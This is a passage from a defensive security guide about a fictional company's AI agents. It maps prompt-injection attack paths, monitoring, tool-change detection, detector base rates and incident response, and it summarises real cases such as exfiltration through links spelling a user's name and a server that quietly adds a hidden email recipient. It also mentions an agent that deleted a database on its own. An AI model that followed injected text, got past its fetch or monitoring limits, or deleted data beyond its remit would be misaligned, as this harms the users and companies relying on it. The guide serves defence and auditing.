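Vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data gets out. Willison points out that they can't do this when users combine tools from several vendors, as MCP encourages them to do. He also distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and has since called even 99% a failing grade. If a filter catches 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

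Willison argues in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. The setting doesn't stop injections, but it relies on fixed rules that an attacker can't get around by persuading the model.

Finding every way out is hard, however. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that came from the user, a search or a page already fetched. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this limit with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude revealed the user's name to the site's owner by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. Tarn should therefore count its coding agent's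 page-fetching server as both a way in and a way out.

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete a database.

### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
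- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that requires all three properties needs a person to approve its actions or another reliable check. Meta's example of an agent without all three is a research assistant that browses freely but has no saved logins and little private data. An internal coding agent can have the other two properties if a filter blocks all text from untrusted authors. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session, for example by browsing first and then permanently losing outside communication before it opens internal systems.

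mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post, welcomed the plain statement that prompt injection is unsolved. Willison also liked the rule at first, because "change state" covers harms that the trifecta leaves out. He then added an objection, which he repeated in a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the power to change state as safe, but this pair can do harm without any private data. An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts on Tarn's public forum could spread an attacker's links, for instance. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

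Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) argues that Meta's rule has already failed in real incidents, but its two cases don't show that. The Amazon Q attack met all three of the rule's conditions, because deleting files and cloud resources changes state. The article counts only two because no data left the machine, which makes the attack a counterexample to the trifecta instead. The other case, Replit's deleted database, involved no attacker, and Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

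A more serious gap is that the rule applies only to one session of one agent. It misses hostile notes saved for a later session, and groups of agents that together have all three properties even though each agent passes the test on its own.

All three of Tarn's agents already break the Rule of Two, so Tarn can't use the rule to decide which one to fix first. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) offers a more precise test. A harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or let untrusted content trigger a capability the agent should not have had. Tarn can check whether either could happen in any group of agents.

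### How often the capabilities occur together

Noma Security, which reported ForcedLeak and GitLost, published an analysis of such combinations in May 2026. It sorted hundreds of popular tool servers and skills by eight categories of risky capability, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data, so connecting an agent to just one of these is enough to give it the whole trifecta.

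Noma describes five dangerous combinations.

| Pattern | What comes together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of sensitive data | Untrusted content, private data and a way out | ContextCrush, in which poisoned documentation made a coding agent copy local files into a GitHub issue |
| Trusted data as the carrier | Hostile text inside records the agent relies on | ForcedLeak |
| Supply-chain compromise | Untrusted content and the power to run any code | DockerDash, in which text in a software image's metadata made Docker's assistant run commands |
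| Destruction without an attacker | Broad capabilities, little supervision and wide permissions | Replit |
| Discreet fraud | A changeable memory and access to payments | An insider plants a note that schedules small transfers |

Security Boulevard also reports that 76% of the servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities, and that 60% of servers and 57% of skills could change state or data. These percentages are not necessarily alarming, because a server for editing files has to change data. Noma sells protection for agents, chose the categories itself and looked at popular products, so the figures may not hold for other products. They also measure only what a tool can do, and ignore any approval step or narrow credential added by the company using it. The figure of one half is still a good reason to check each server for the complete trifecta.

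### Turning the inventory into a graph

Tarn can find combinations that span several agents by drawing its inventory as a directed graph. Agents, systems and sources of text are the nodes, and each connection is an arrow pointing the way content or commands travel. A connection that works both ways gets two arrows. An attack path is a route along the arrows from untrusted content to a harmful action.

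*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives a small example. A user asks one agent to read a new text message, which says to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, and the first agent forwards the request. The stranger who sent the message has no direct connection to the phone's settings, but the graph contains a route to them. The paper's proposed system builds this graph while the agents run and clears it at the end of each round, so it would miss a path that starts in one round and finishes in a later one.

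Dehghantanha proposes a similar graph for planning. Each arrow carries the attacker's technique and whatever must be true for it to work, and the defender marks the arrows that a safeguard could block. The paper also defines a privilege-escalation distance (PED):

PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

Here U is the set of untrusted inputs, Π is the set of privileged actions, and dist is the number of arrows on the shortest route between them. A higher number means more barriers. Other proposed measures include the unsafe action rate (the share of test scenarios where the agent breaks policy) and the expected amount of money an attacker could make the agent spend in a fixed time.

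Dehghantanha reports no measured values for any of these, calls the test harness conceptual and asks for more empirical work, so the paper gives no evidence that agents with a greater distance suffer fewer successful attacks. Every arrow also counts equally towards the distance, although a strict permission check is a far better barrier than a model's judgement.

You can map nine connections by hand, but a larger company needs software. *ATAG* (2025) finds all the attack paths in a multi-agent application and sorts them by risk score. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it extends MulVAL, an older attack-graph tool, by adding the layout of the agents and a database of language-model weaknesses. *AgentLens* (2026) builds its graph from an agent's implementation, treats built-in guardrails as conditions that an attacker must satisfy or bypass, and uses the paths it finds to guide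 tests. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) also includes run-time events, so that an auditor can judge whether a particular chain of actions broke a rule.

### Tarn's attack paths

Text from strangers can enter Tarn's nine connections at five points: the ticket inbox (row 1), delivery notes (row 2), outside code in the repository (row 5), pages from the tool server (row 6) and logs (row 9). Four connections can be used to do harm: e-mail (row 3), code changes (row 5), calls to the outside tool server (row 6) and the deployment role (row 8).

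That makes 20 pairs of entry and exit, 15 of which have a path. Text can reach all four exits from the support agent (A), three from the coding agent (B) and one from the operations agent (C). C also hands tasks to A and B, which the nine rows leave out. With those handoffs included, all 20 pairs have a path.

To compare the paths, suppose that hostile text takes over A in 20% of attempts, and that B and C each fall in 30% of attempts once the text reaches them. These rates are invented. An attack that goes from a ticket through all three agents to the cloud then succeeds with a probability of

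0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018

or 1.8% per attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

| Path | Arrows | Harm | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry → C → role | 2 | Live services changed or deleted | 0.3 |
| Web page → B → tool server | 2 | Private code leaves | 0.3 |
| Ticket → A → e-mail | 2 | Customer records leave | 0.2 |
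| Web page → B → C → role | 3 | Live services changed or deleted | 0.09 |
| Ticket → A → C → role | 3 | Live services changed or deleted | 0.06 |
| Ticket → A → B → C → role | 4 | Live services changed or deleted | 0.018 |

The direct path from A to C exists only because A and B share a key. An attack along it is more than three times as likely to succeed as one along the longer path that Tarn's staff knew about. Log entries are even more dangerous because C reads them itself, so an attacker doesn't have to compromise another agent first.

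The two paths that end in a leak require both a route on the graph and an agent that can read private data worth stealing, so Tarn must check which private data each agent on those paths can read. For example, A leaks customer records only because it can also query the customer database.

Tarn's privilege-escalation distance is 2. It would still be 2 if Tarn closed every path to the cloud, because theft by e-mail would still be possible. Tarn should therefore calculate the distance separately for each harmful action.

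### Removing one connection at a time

The next table shows what happens to the longest path when Tarn changes one connection, and which other paths to the deployment role stay open.

| Change | Longest path, per attempt | Over 100 attempts | Other paths to the role | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 84% | Shared key, web page, log | None |
| Separate keys; C refuses A | 0.018 | 84% | Web page, log | None |
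| Fixed-format reports from A to B | 0.0018 | 16% | Shared key, web page, log | Customers' own descriptions of a fault |
| Remove A → B | 0 | 0% | Shared key, web page, log | Staff retype fault reports |
| Remove B → C | 0 | 0% | Shared key, log | Developers start each release |
| Take the role from C | 0 | 0% | None | Staff carry out each release |
| Close the inbox to A | 0 | 0% | Web page, log | Most of what A is for |

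In the third row, a fixed format cuts the chance of taking over B from 0.3 to 0.03, which is another invented figure. A manager who watched only the longest path would remove the link from A to B and leave the easier path through the shared key open. Replacing the key closes that more dangerous path and takes no work, though it doesn't change the longest path.

Tarn can often restrict a connection instead of removing it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) splits an agent into a planner that reads untrusted material but can't use privileged tools, and a worker that can use them but sees only labelled summaries or extracted fields. A summary can still carry a false claim from the planner to the worker, as Tarn's certificate ticket did.

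The "quarantined reader" in *L3M* (2026) lets much less through. A temporary agent with no network, files or other access reads a bug report and answers one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The surrounding program treats any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "unclear". A hostile report can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't get an instruction through. This works for sorting and routing, but not for B's work on a fault, which depends on the details.

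Human approval is the usual restriction on C's role, and its value varies widely. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If Tarn's approver did no better, the longest path would still succeed in about 1.6% of attempts, which gives a 79% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A release approval should work better because it comes up less often.

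Anthropic says its automated check, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing step-by-step approval, and an October update extends the check to most Claude apps. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the human reviewers' poor performance is easy to believe.

### Why the percentages mislead

The 84% figure assumes that every attempt is independent. If a certain hostile ticket instead either always works against Tarn's agents or never does, and the chance that it works is 1.8%, then sending it 100 times leaves the chance at 1.8%. Real attempts fall somewhere between these cases, so with the same average success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works could be almost anywhere from 1.8% to 84%.

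The steps within one attempt also depend on each other. The rate for B has to come from tests that show it messages from a misled A, rather than a stranger's web page. If A and B use the same model, a text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Multiplying rates from separate tests would then make the path look safer than it is.

Attackers also change their methods when an attack fails. *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* dates from October 2025, so its success rates may not apply to current models, but a rate measured with a fixed set of attacks is still weak evidence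 of how a defence will perform against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

More recently, Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* explains that the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. It adds that the researcher Johann Rehberger later reported success in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs. If all 720 attempts were independent, the result would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, it only rules out a rate above about 4%, and only for attacks like those in the test.

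Tarn has even less evidence about its own agents. If all three invented rates were half as high, the longest path would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If they were twice as high, at least one success would be almost certain.

### What to cut first

Part of the ranking doesn't depend on the rates. The path through the shared key needs A and C to fail, while the longest path also needs B to fail, so the longest path can't be easier to attack, provided C trusts a request from A as much as one from B. Every path to the cloud in the graph also ends at C's role, so removing that role closes them all, along with any undiscovered path that runs through C.

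Other parts of the ranking are guesses. Tarn doesn't know whether B or A is easier to mislead, so it can't tell whether a web page or the shared key is the easier way to the cloud. It shouldn't spend long on this, since both paths need closing.

The work lost and the chance of undoing the harm then settle most of the order:

1. Give A and B separate keys and make C refuse requests from A. This loses no legitimate work.
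2. Send A's replies only to the address on file. This closes the theft by e-mail, which nobody can undo, and staff can handle the rare reply that has to go elsewhere.
3. Take the deployment role from C. Building the replacement takes longer, so Tarn should withdraw the role's permission to delete data immediately. Ordinary releases rarely need it.
4. Stop B from fetching web pages in any session where it can read private code. A separate agent without access to the code can do the fetching, and a developer can pass on what B needs.
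5. Put A's fault reports to B in a fixed format. After step 3 this no longer protects the cloud, but a misled B could still change the code.

Steps 4 and 5 could change places. If B rarely needs the web but handles dozens of customer fault reports a day, strangers have many more chances to reach it through the reports than through the web, and Tarn should restrict the reports first.

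## Monitoring the connections once they are in use

After Tarn has cut its worst connections, strangers can still write to its support agent, and publishers can still change the tools its agents use. The success rates in Tarn's attack paths were also guesses. Tarn therefore needs records of what its agents do, and alarms for the few actions that somebody should check immediately.

### What to record

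An investigator usually starts with the damage, such as a refund nobody can explain, and works back to the text or request that led to it. To make that possible, Tarn should record:

- Request: who or what started the task, and in what words.
- Content read: each text the agent received, where it came from and who could have written it.
- Tool call: the tool's name and version, and the exact arguments.
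- Credential: the identifier of the key or role the agent presented, never the key itself.
- Result: what came back, including errors and refusals.
- Hand-off: which agent received a task, with a number that links it to the original request.

Here is a log of one customer's fault report after Tarn introduced the fixed message format and the maintainer's check. A is the support agent and B is the coding agent.

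| Time | Task | Who | Action and arguments | Credential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | 88 | Employee | Asks A to handle ticket 5120 | Staff login | Task 88 starts |
| 09:14:03 | 88 | A | Read ticket 5120 (writer: customer) | mail-read-A | Text 7c1e |
| 09:14:09 | 88 | A | Report fault: ticket 5120, driver 4.2, "update fails" | agent-key-A | Waits for a maintainer |
| 09:31:40 | 88 | Maintainer | Approves the report after reading text 7c1e | Staff login | Task 88.1 starts for B |
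| 09:32:15 | 88.1 | B | Read the updater's code (writer: developers) | repo-B | Text a904 |
| 09:36:55 | 88.1 | B | Open a pull request for the updater | repo-B | Pull request 311 |

The codes 7c1e and a904 are shortened fingerprints of texts that Tarn stores elsewhere. If pull request 311 turns out to weaken the updater, Tarn can follow the task numbers back to the customer's ticket. Tarn can't prove from the log that the ticket caused the weakness, because B may simply have written bad code.

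A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also records the agent's current plan and the version of the policy that allowed the call. An investigator could then find every call that used a particular token after the agent changed its plan.

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Tarn should also keep these logs separate from the ones its operations agent reads. Otherwise, a hostile ticket saved as evidence could mislead that agent too.

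### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. A trace describes one job as a set of spans, each covering a single operation such as a tool call. The project's conventions for generative AI name the fields in these spans, so one monitoring product can read data from different makers' agents. They also cover MCP, including a way to pass a trace's identifier from the agent to a tool server.

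OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for a company that sells a gateway, reports that on 21 August the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. *NovaFabric* (2026) still listed no tagged release a week later.

Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. An alarm that searches for the old name could stop working without an error message. Tarn should pin the version it uses and, after an update, trigger each alarm to check that it still works.

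The default settings also leave out much of what an investigator needs. In the April text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the fields for a tool call's arguments and result are optional and off by default. With these defaults, Tarn's log could show that the support agent sent an e-mail but not to whom. The conventions also have no tool-call fields for the credential or the writer of the content, so Tarn has to add both.

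These OpenTelemetry defaults are reasonable because the content is often sensitive. A complete log of the support agent would bring together the customer records that Tarn's database view keeps separate. It would also contain any password a customer or developer pasted into a message.

Full logs are also very large, because the model reads the whole context again at every step. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 2,000 characters, saving the entire context at every step takes 420,000 characters, while saving only the new text takes 40,000. For production systems with large or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing that content separately and putting only a reference in the trace, as Tarn's log does with its fingerprints.

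This also lets Tarn set different rules for each part. It could keep the short log for a year and the full texts for 30 days, remove recognisable secrets before saving, and let only investigators open the texts. Hostile text can sit in a database for months before an agent reads it, and by then the saved copy may have been deleted. Tarn should therefore record the text again when an agent reads it, so that the 30 days start then.

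### Where to watch

Tarn can collect these records in four places, and each place misses something that another can show.

| Place | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | The request, the context, loaded skills and every tool call the program makes | What a tool server does after the call; anything an attacker changes by taking over the program |
| Gateway between agents and tool servers | Calls that pass through it, with the agent's identity, arguments and results | Local tools, planning, and calls that go round it |
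| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network addresses contacted | The request behind an action; the contents of encrypted traffic; actions on remote services |
| Audit log of the target service | What changed, and under which identity, even if a thief used the credential elsewhere | The text that led to the change; often, reads of individual records |

Tarn can set up a gateway once for several agents, and the gateway can block calls as well as record them. But a coding agent that calls a web service from its command shell may bypass the gateway unless the network blocks every other route.

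Monitoring through the operating system shows what a program does even if the program's own log is false, but it works less well for agents that run inside another system. Canale and Soulis tested several likely blind spots, including an agent inside WSL 2 (a Linux system that runs within Windows) and one that reached its model through an undeclared relay.

The e-mail server postmark-mcp shows why the target service's records matter. The server added a hidden recipient after the agent called it to send a message, so the agent's log and a gateway would both have recorded a normal call. At the operating-system level, the connection to Postmark would also have looked normal. The extra address would most likely appear in Postmark's own record of the message.

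Comparing records from two systems is often more useful than watching one system closely. If the payment system records a refund under the support agent's identity and the agent's log contains no matching call, somebody may have stolen the credential. If the log contains a call that the payment system never received, something between them may have failed or interfered. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems for this kind of cross-check. To match the records reliably, Tarn should pass the task number to the target service if it has a field for it.

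The effect of a skill is hard to find in any of these places. A program can log a tool call's inputs and outputs. With a skill, the log can show that the agent loaded the instructions and later deleted a file, but Noma Security argues in a report summarised by Help Net Security that linking the two is guesswork. Other text in the context may have led to the deletion, or the model may have made a mistake. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its recorded states.

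An experiment can give better evidence than the log. Tarn can repeat the task on an isolated copy, ten times with the skill and ten times without it. If the agent deletes the file in eight of the runs with the skill and in none of the others, the skill is very probably responsible. Tarn needs the exact version of the skill and the texts the agent read to run this experiment, which is another reason to keep them.

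### Detecting a changed tool

Tarn approves a tool on the basis of its code and description, so it needs to know when either changes. A hash, the fingerprint used for skills and package lists, makes the comparison easy. It is a short code computed from a text or file, and changing a single character produces a different code. Microsoft recommends monitoring all external tool definitions for changes. At Tarn the check could work like this:

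1. When a reviewer approves a server, a small program saves the version and a hash of all its files, including the packages it depends on.
2. The program requests the tool list, puts the tools in alphabetical order, and saves a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs. Without a fixed order, a harmless rearrangement would look like a change.
3. Tarn stores the approved hashes where neither the agents nor the server can write.
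4. Before every start, the program compares the files. It has to do this first, because starting a local server already runs its code.
5. After the start, it compares the tool list before passing the list to the model. It repeats this whenever the agent's host fetches a new list.
6. If anything differs, the program stops the server and shows a reviewer the old and new versions side by side. The agent works without the server until somebody approves the change.

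The last step will sometimes interrupt work because someone corrected a spelling mistake. That is tolerable if Tarn updates its servers on planned days, because changes at other times should then be rare.

Checking only a tool's description would miss malicious code. To test a defence called *ToolGuardian* (2026), researchers built eight malicious versions of tools from real open-source servers without changing their descriptions. For a local server, comparing file hashes catches such changes.

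Tarn can't make that comparison for a remote server, because it never receives the files. The publisher can replace the code and keep the description, and Tarn can't verify the version number the publisher reports. A hostile publisher could also send the approved list to Tarn's checking program and a different one to the agent, unless both use the same connection. Regular test calls with known answers catch careless changes, but a malicious server can answer them correctly and still copy the data. So Tarn has to rely on limiting what it sends to a remote server and what the server's credential allows.

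Hashes also can't verify content that changes by design. Tarn's page-fetching server could pass every comparison and still return a hostile web page, and a skill that fetches its instructions from a website could pass and still load hostile instructions.

### How well detectors work

Some detectors look for harmful content before an agent loads it. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) tested a program that screens skill files in two stages. First it searches each file for 530 suspicious patterns. If it finds any, a language model reads the surrounding passages and judges them. About two-thirds of the files did not need the model, and the average check took 0.8 seconds.

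They tested it on 1,500 real skills that they treated as harmless and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written for a benchmark.

| Program | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 77% | 1.1% |
| ClawVet | 89% | 50% |
| SkillScanner, fixed rules | 47% | 17% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 18% | 0.7% |

SkillGate best balances catching attacks against avoiding false alarms, though its makers ran the comparison. ClawVet catches more attacks but flags half of the harmless files. SkillScanner with a model raises the fewest false alarms because it flags hardly anything. The comparison also didn't test attacks adapted to SkillGate. An attacker who read its open-source patterns could try to write a file that matches none of them, and by default SkillGate would then never send the file to its language model.

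Results like these may not hold for skills from other sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 9,740 skills from 13 sources. Trained detectors did well on skills from the same sources as their training data, but flagged too many harmless skills from unfamiliar sources. Existing scanners avoided false alarms largely because they flagged too little, so they missed malicious skills. This is consistent with the low agreement among ClawHub's scanners.

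SkillGate does nothing after the agent loads a file. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a way to monitor what the agent does. Before the agent sees any outside text, a model reads the user's request and writes a plan that lists the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments, and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. Because the plan is written first, a hostile e-mail that the agent reads later can't add a tool to it.

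Shavit, who works for the security vendor Silverfort, replayed logs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attacks. On the tasks he set aside for the final test, the full check cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks.

Much of the trouble came from the agent looking things up, so Shavit exempted tools that only read the user's own data, since an attack does its damage when the agent changes or sends something. He also dropped the rules about order. After these changes, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and 27.6% of harmless tasks had a flag. When a second model reviewed the flagged calls, the share of harmless tasks with a flag fell to 21.1%, and the model let through none of the harmful calls it reviewed. It didn't see the tools' output, so hostile text in a document couldn't reach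 it directly.

One interrupted task in five is still too many for an agent that works overnight. AgentDojo includes a simpler method, in which a model chooses the permitted tools beforehand. It let through 6.5% of attacks without losing useful work. Shavit's numbers also come only from old logs. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the check, so it couldn't show whether the check helps.

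Shavit also tested detectors that learn a user's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. At a 5% false alarm rate, they found only 7% to 12% of hijacked sessions, compared with 76% for the check against the plan. A hijacked agent may use its usual tools and change only the recipient, which is a reason to write down what a task permits rather than rely on attacks looking unusual.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss data planted early in a session, because no single step looks abnormal. Microsoft's red team found that defenders would have had to analyse the whole session, and most of the systems it attacked had no way to do that.

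### Rare attacks and false alarms

A test with a high proportion of attacks makes a detector look more useful than it will be in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test data.

They then calculated that if 2% of sessions contained an attack, one of their own detectors would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one, even though it scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time.

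Attacks probably make up much less than 2% of individual tool calls. Suppose a large company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, 10 of them hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it raises 9.5 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day to check them all.

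The share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of calls that are hostile, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, F matters far more than D, as the second and third rows of the next table show.

The company can also limit alarms to high-impact actions, such as refunds, e-mails to new addresses, deployments and permission changes. Suppose these make up 500 of the 100,000 calls and include 8 of the 10 hostile ones.

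| Calls checked | Detection | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| All 100,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0% |
| All 100,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 500 high-impact | 95% | 1% | 13 | 7.6 | 61% |
| 500 high-impact | 95% | 5% | 32 | 7.6 | 24% |

The last row accounts for harmless high-impact actions, which may resemble attacks more than ordinary calls do. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, the share of alerts that were real varied from about 4% to 12% when only the proportion of harmless sessions that looked suspicious changed. Even with five times the false-alarm rate, one person could check the resulting 32 alarms in a morning.

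The company gives up alarms for two hostile calls. If those calls only read data inside the company, the attacker still needs another step to do harm, and that step may raise an alarm. But fetching a web page has to count as high-impact, because the address can carry data out of the company. Calls that aren't high-impact should stay in the log so an investigator can search them later.

The base rate affects SkillGate too. Malicious files made up 9.1% of its test, and about 87% of the files it flagged were malicious. In February, Snyk's researchers confirmed 1.9% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious. At that rate, about 57% of the files SkillGate flagged would be malicious. It would still be useful, because a company installs few skills and can read each one that is flagged.

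A detector also needs retesting when Tarn adds tools or changes what its agents do. Several detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, was trained on neither benchmark and separated attacks from harmless sessions well. But with an open model and AlignmentCheck's standard decision rule, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate.

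Tarn makes far fewer calls than the company in this example, so it can start with exact rules. It can raise an alarm when the payment system shows a refund that no agent requested, when a tool's hash changes, or when somebody uses a fake key that Tarn planted where no task needs it. These rules miss many attacks, but their alarms nearly always deserve attention.

### What to do after an alarm

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. For Tarn, the order should be:

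1. **Suspend the agent.** Stop its current task, its scheduled jobs and any tasks it has handed to other agents. Save a copy of its container and memory before deleting anything, because they may hold the only evidence.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Suspending the agent doesn't stop a thief who has copied its token. Tarn should use the inventory to find every key the agent held or could read, cancel them all and end their open sessions.
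3. **Look for access that survives revocation.** In the cloud this includes changed trust policies like those in the wfx-loot attack. Elsewhere it may be a mail-forwarding rule, a newly approved app, an edited configuration file or a hostile note in the agent's memory.
4. **Restore.** Use a copy from before the agent first read the hostile text, which may be weeks older than the first alarm. Close the connection that let the text in, issue new credentials, and let the agent read for a while before it can change anything again.

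New credentials have to wait until the fourth step, for the same reason as in the cloud clean-up. While the operations agent is suspended, somebody has to release urgent fixes by hand, so at least two people at Tarn should know how.

The first step can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. But if every alarm suspends the agent, false alarms will stop useful work, and an attacker could trigger them on purpose. By default, Tarn should hold only the suspicious action, and suspend the whole agent only when an exact rule fires or a person confirms the attack.

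### An auditor's test of the monitoring

An auditor can learn more from a few trials than from the monitoring policy. With Tarn's permission and invented data, these take about a day:

1. Choose a refund and a release from the target services' own logs, and ask Tarn to trace each to the original request and to the texts the agent read. Choosing from the agents' logs would prove less, because it would leave out any action they failed to record. An hour should be enough for both.
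2. Change one word in the description of a test tool and restart the agent. The tool should not load, and a reviewer should receive both versions.
3. Use a test copy of an agent's credential from another machine. Somebody should notice an action that matches no call in the agent's log.
4. Try to change a log entry from the agent's machine, using the agent's credentials. The attempt should fail and appear in the log.
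5. Ask Tarn to suspend a test agent and revoke its credentials, then try the old token and any session that was already open. Both should fail.
6. Ask for last month's alarms, with the time each one waited and what the person who checked it decided.

Tarn could pass the first five trials and still miss real attacks if nobody reads its alarms. If an auditor finds hundreds of unopened alarms in the sixth trial, they should ask Tarn to reduce the number of alarms before Tarn buys another detector.
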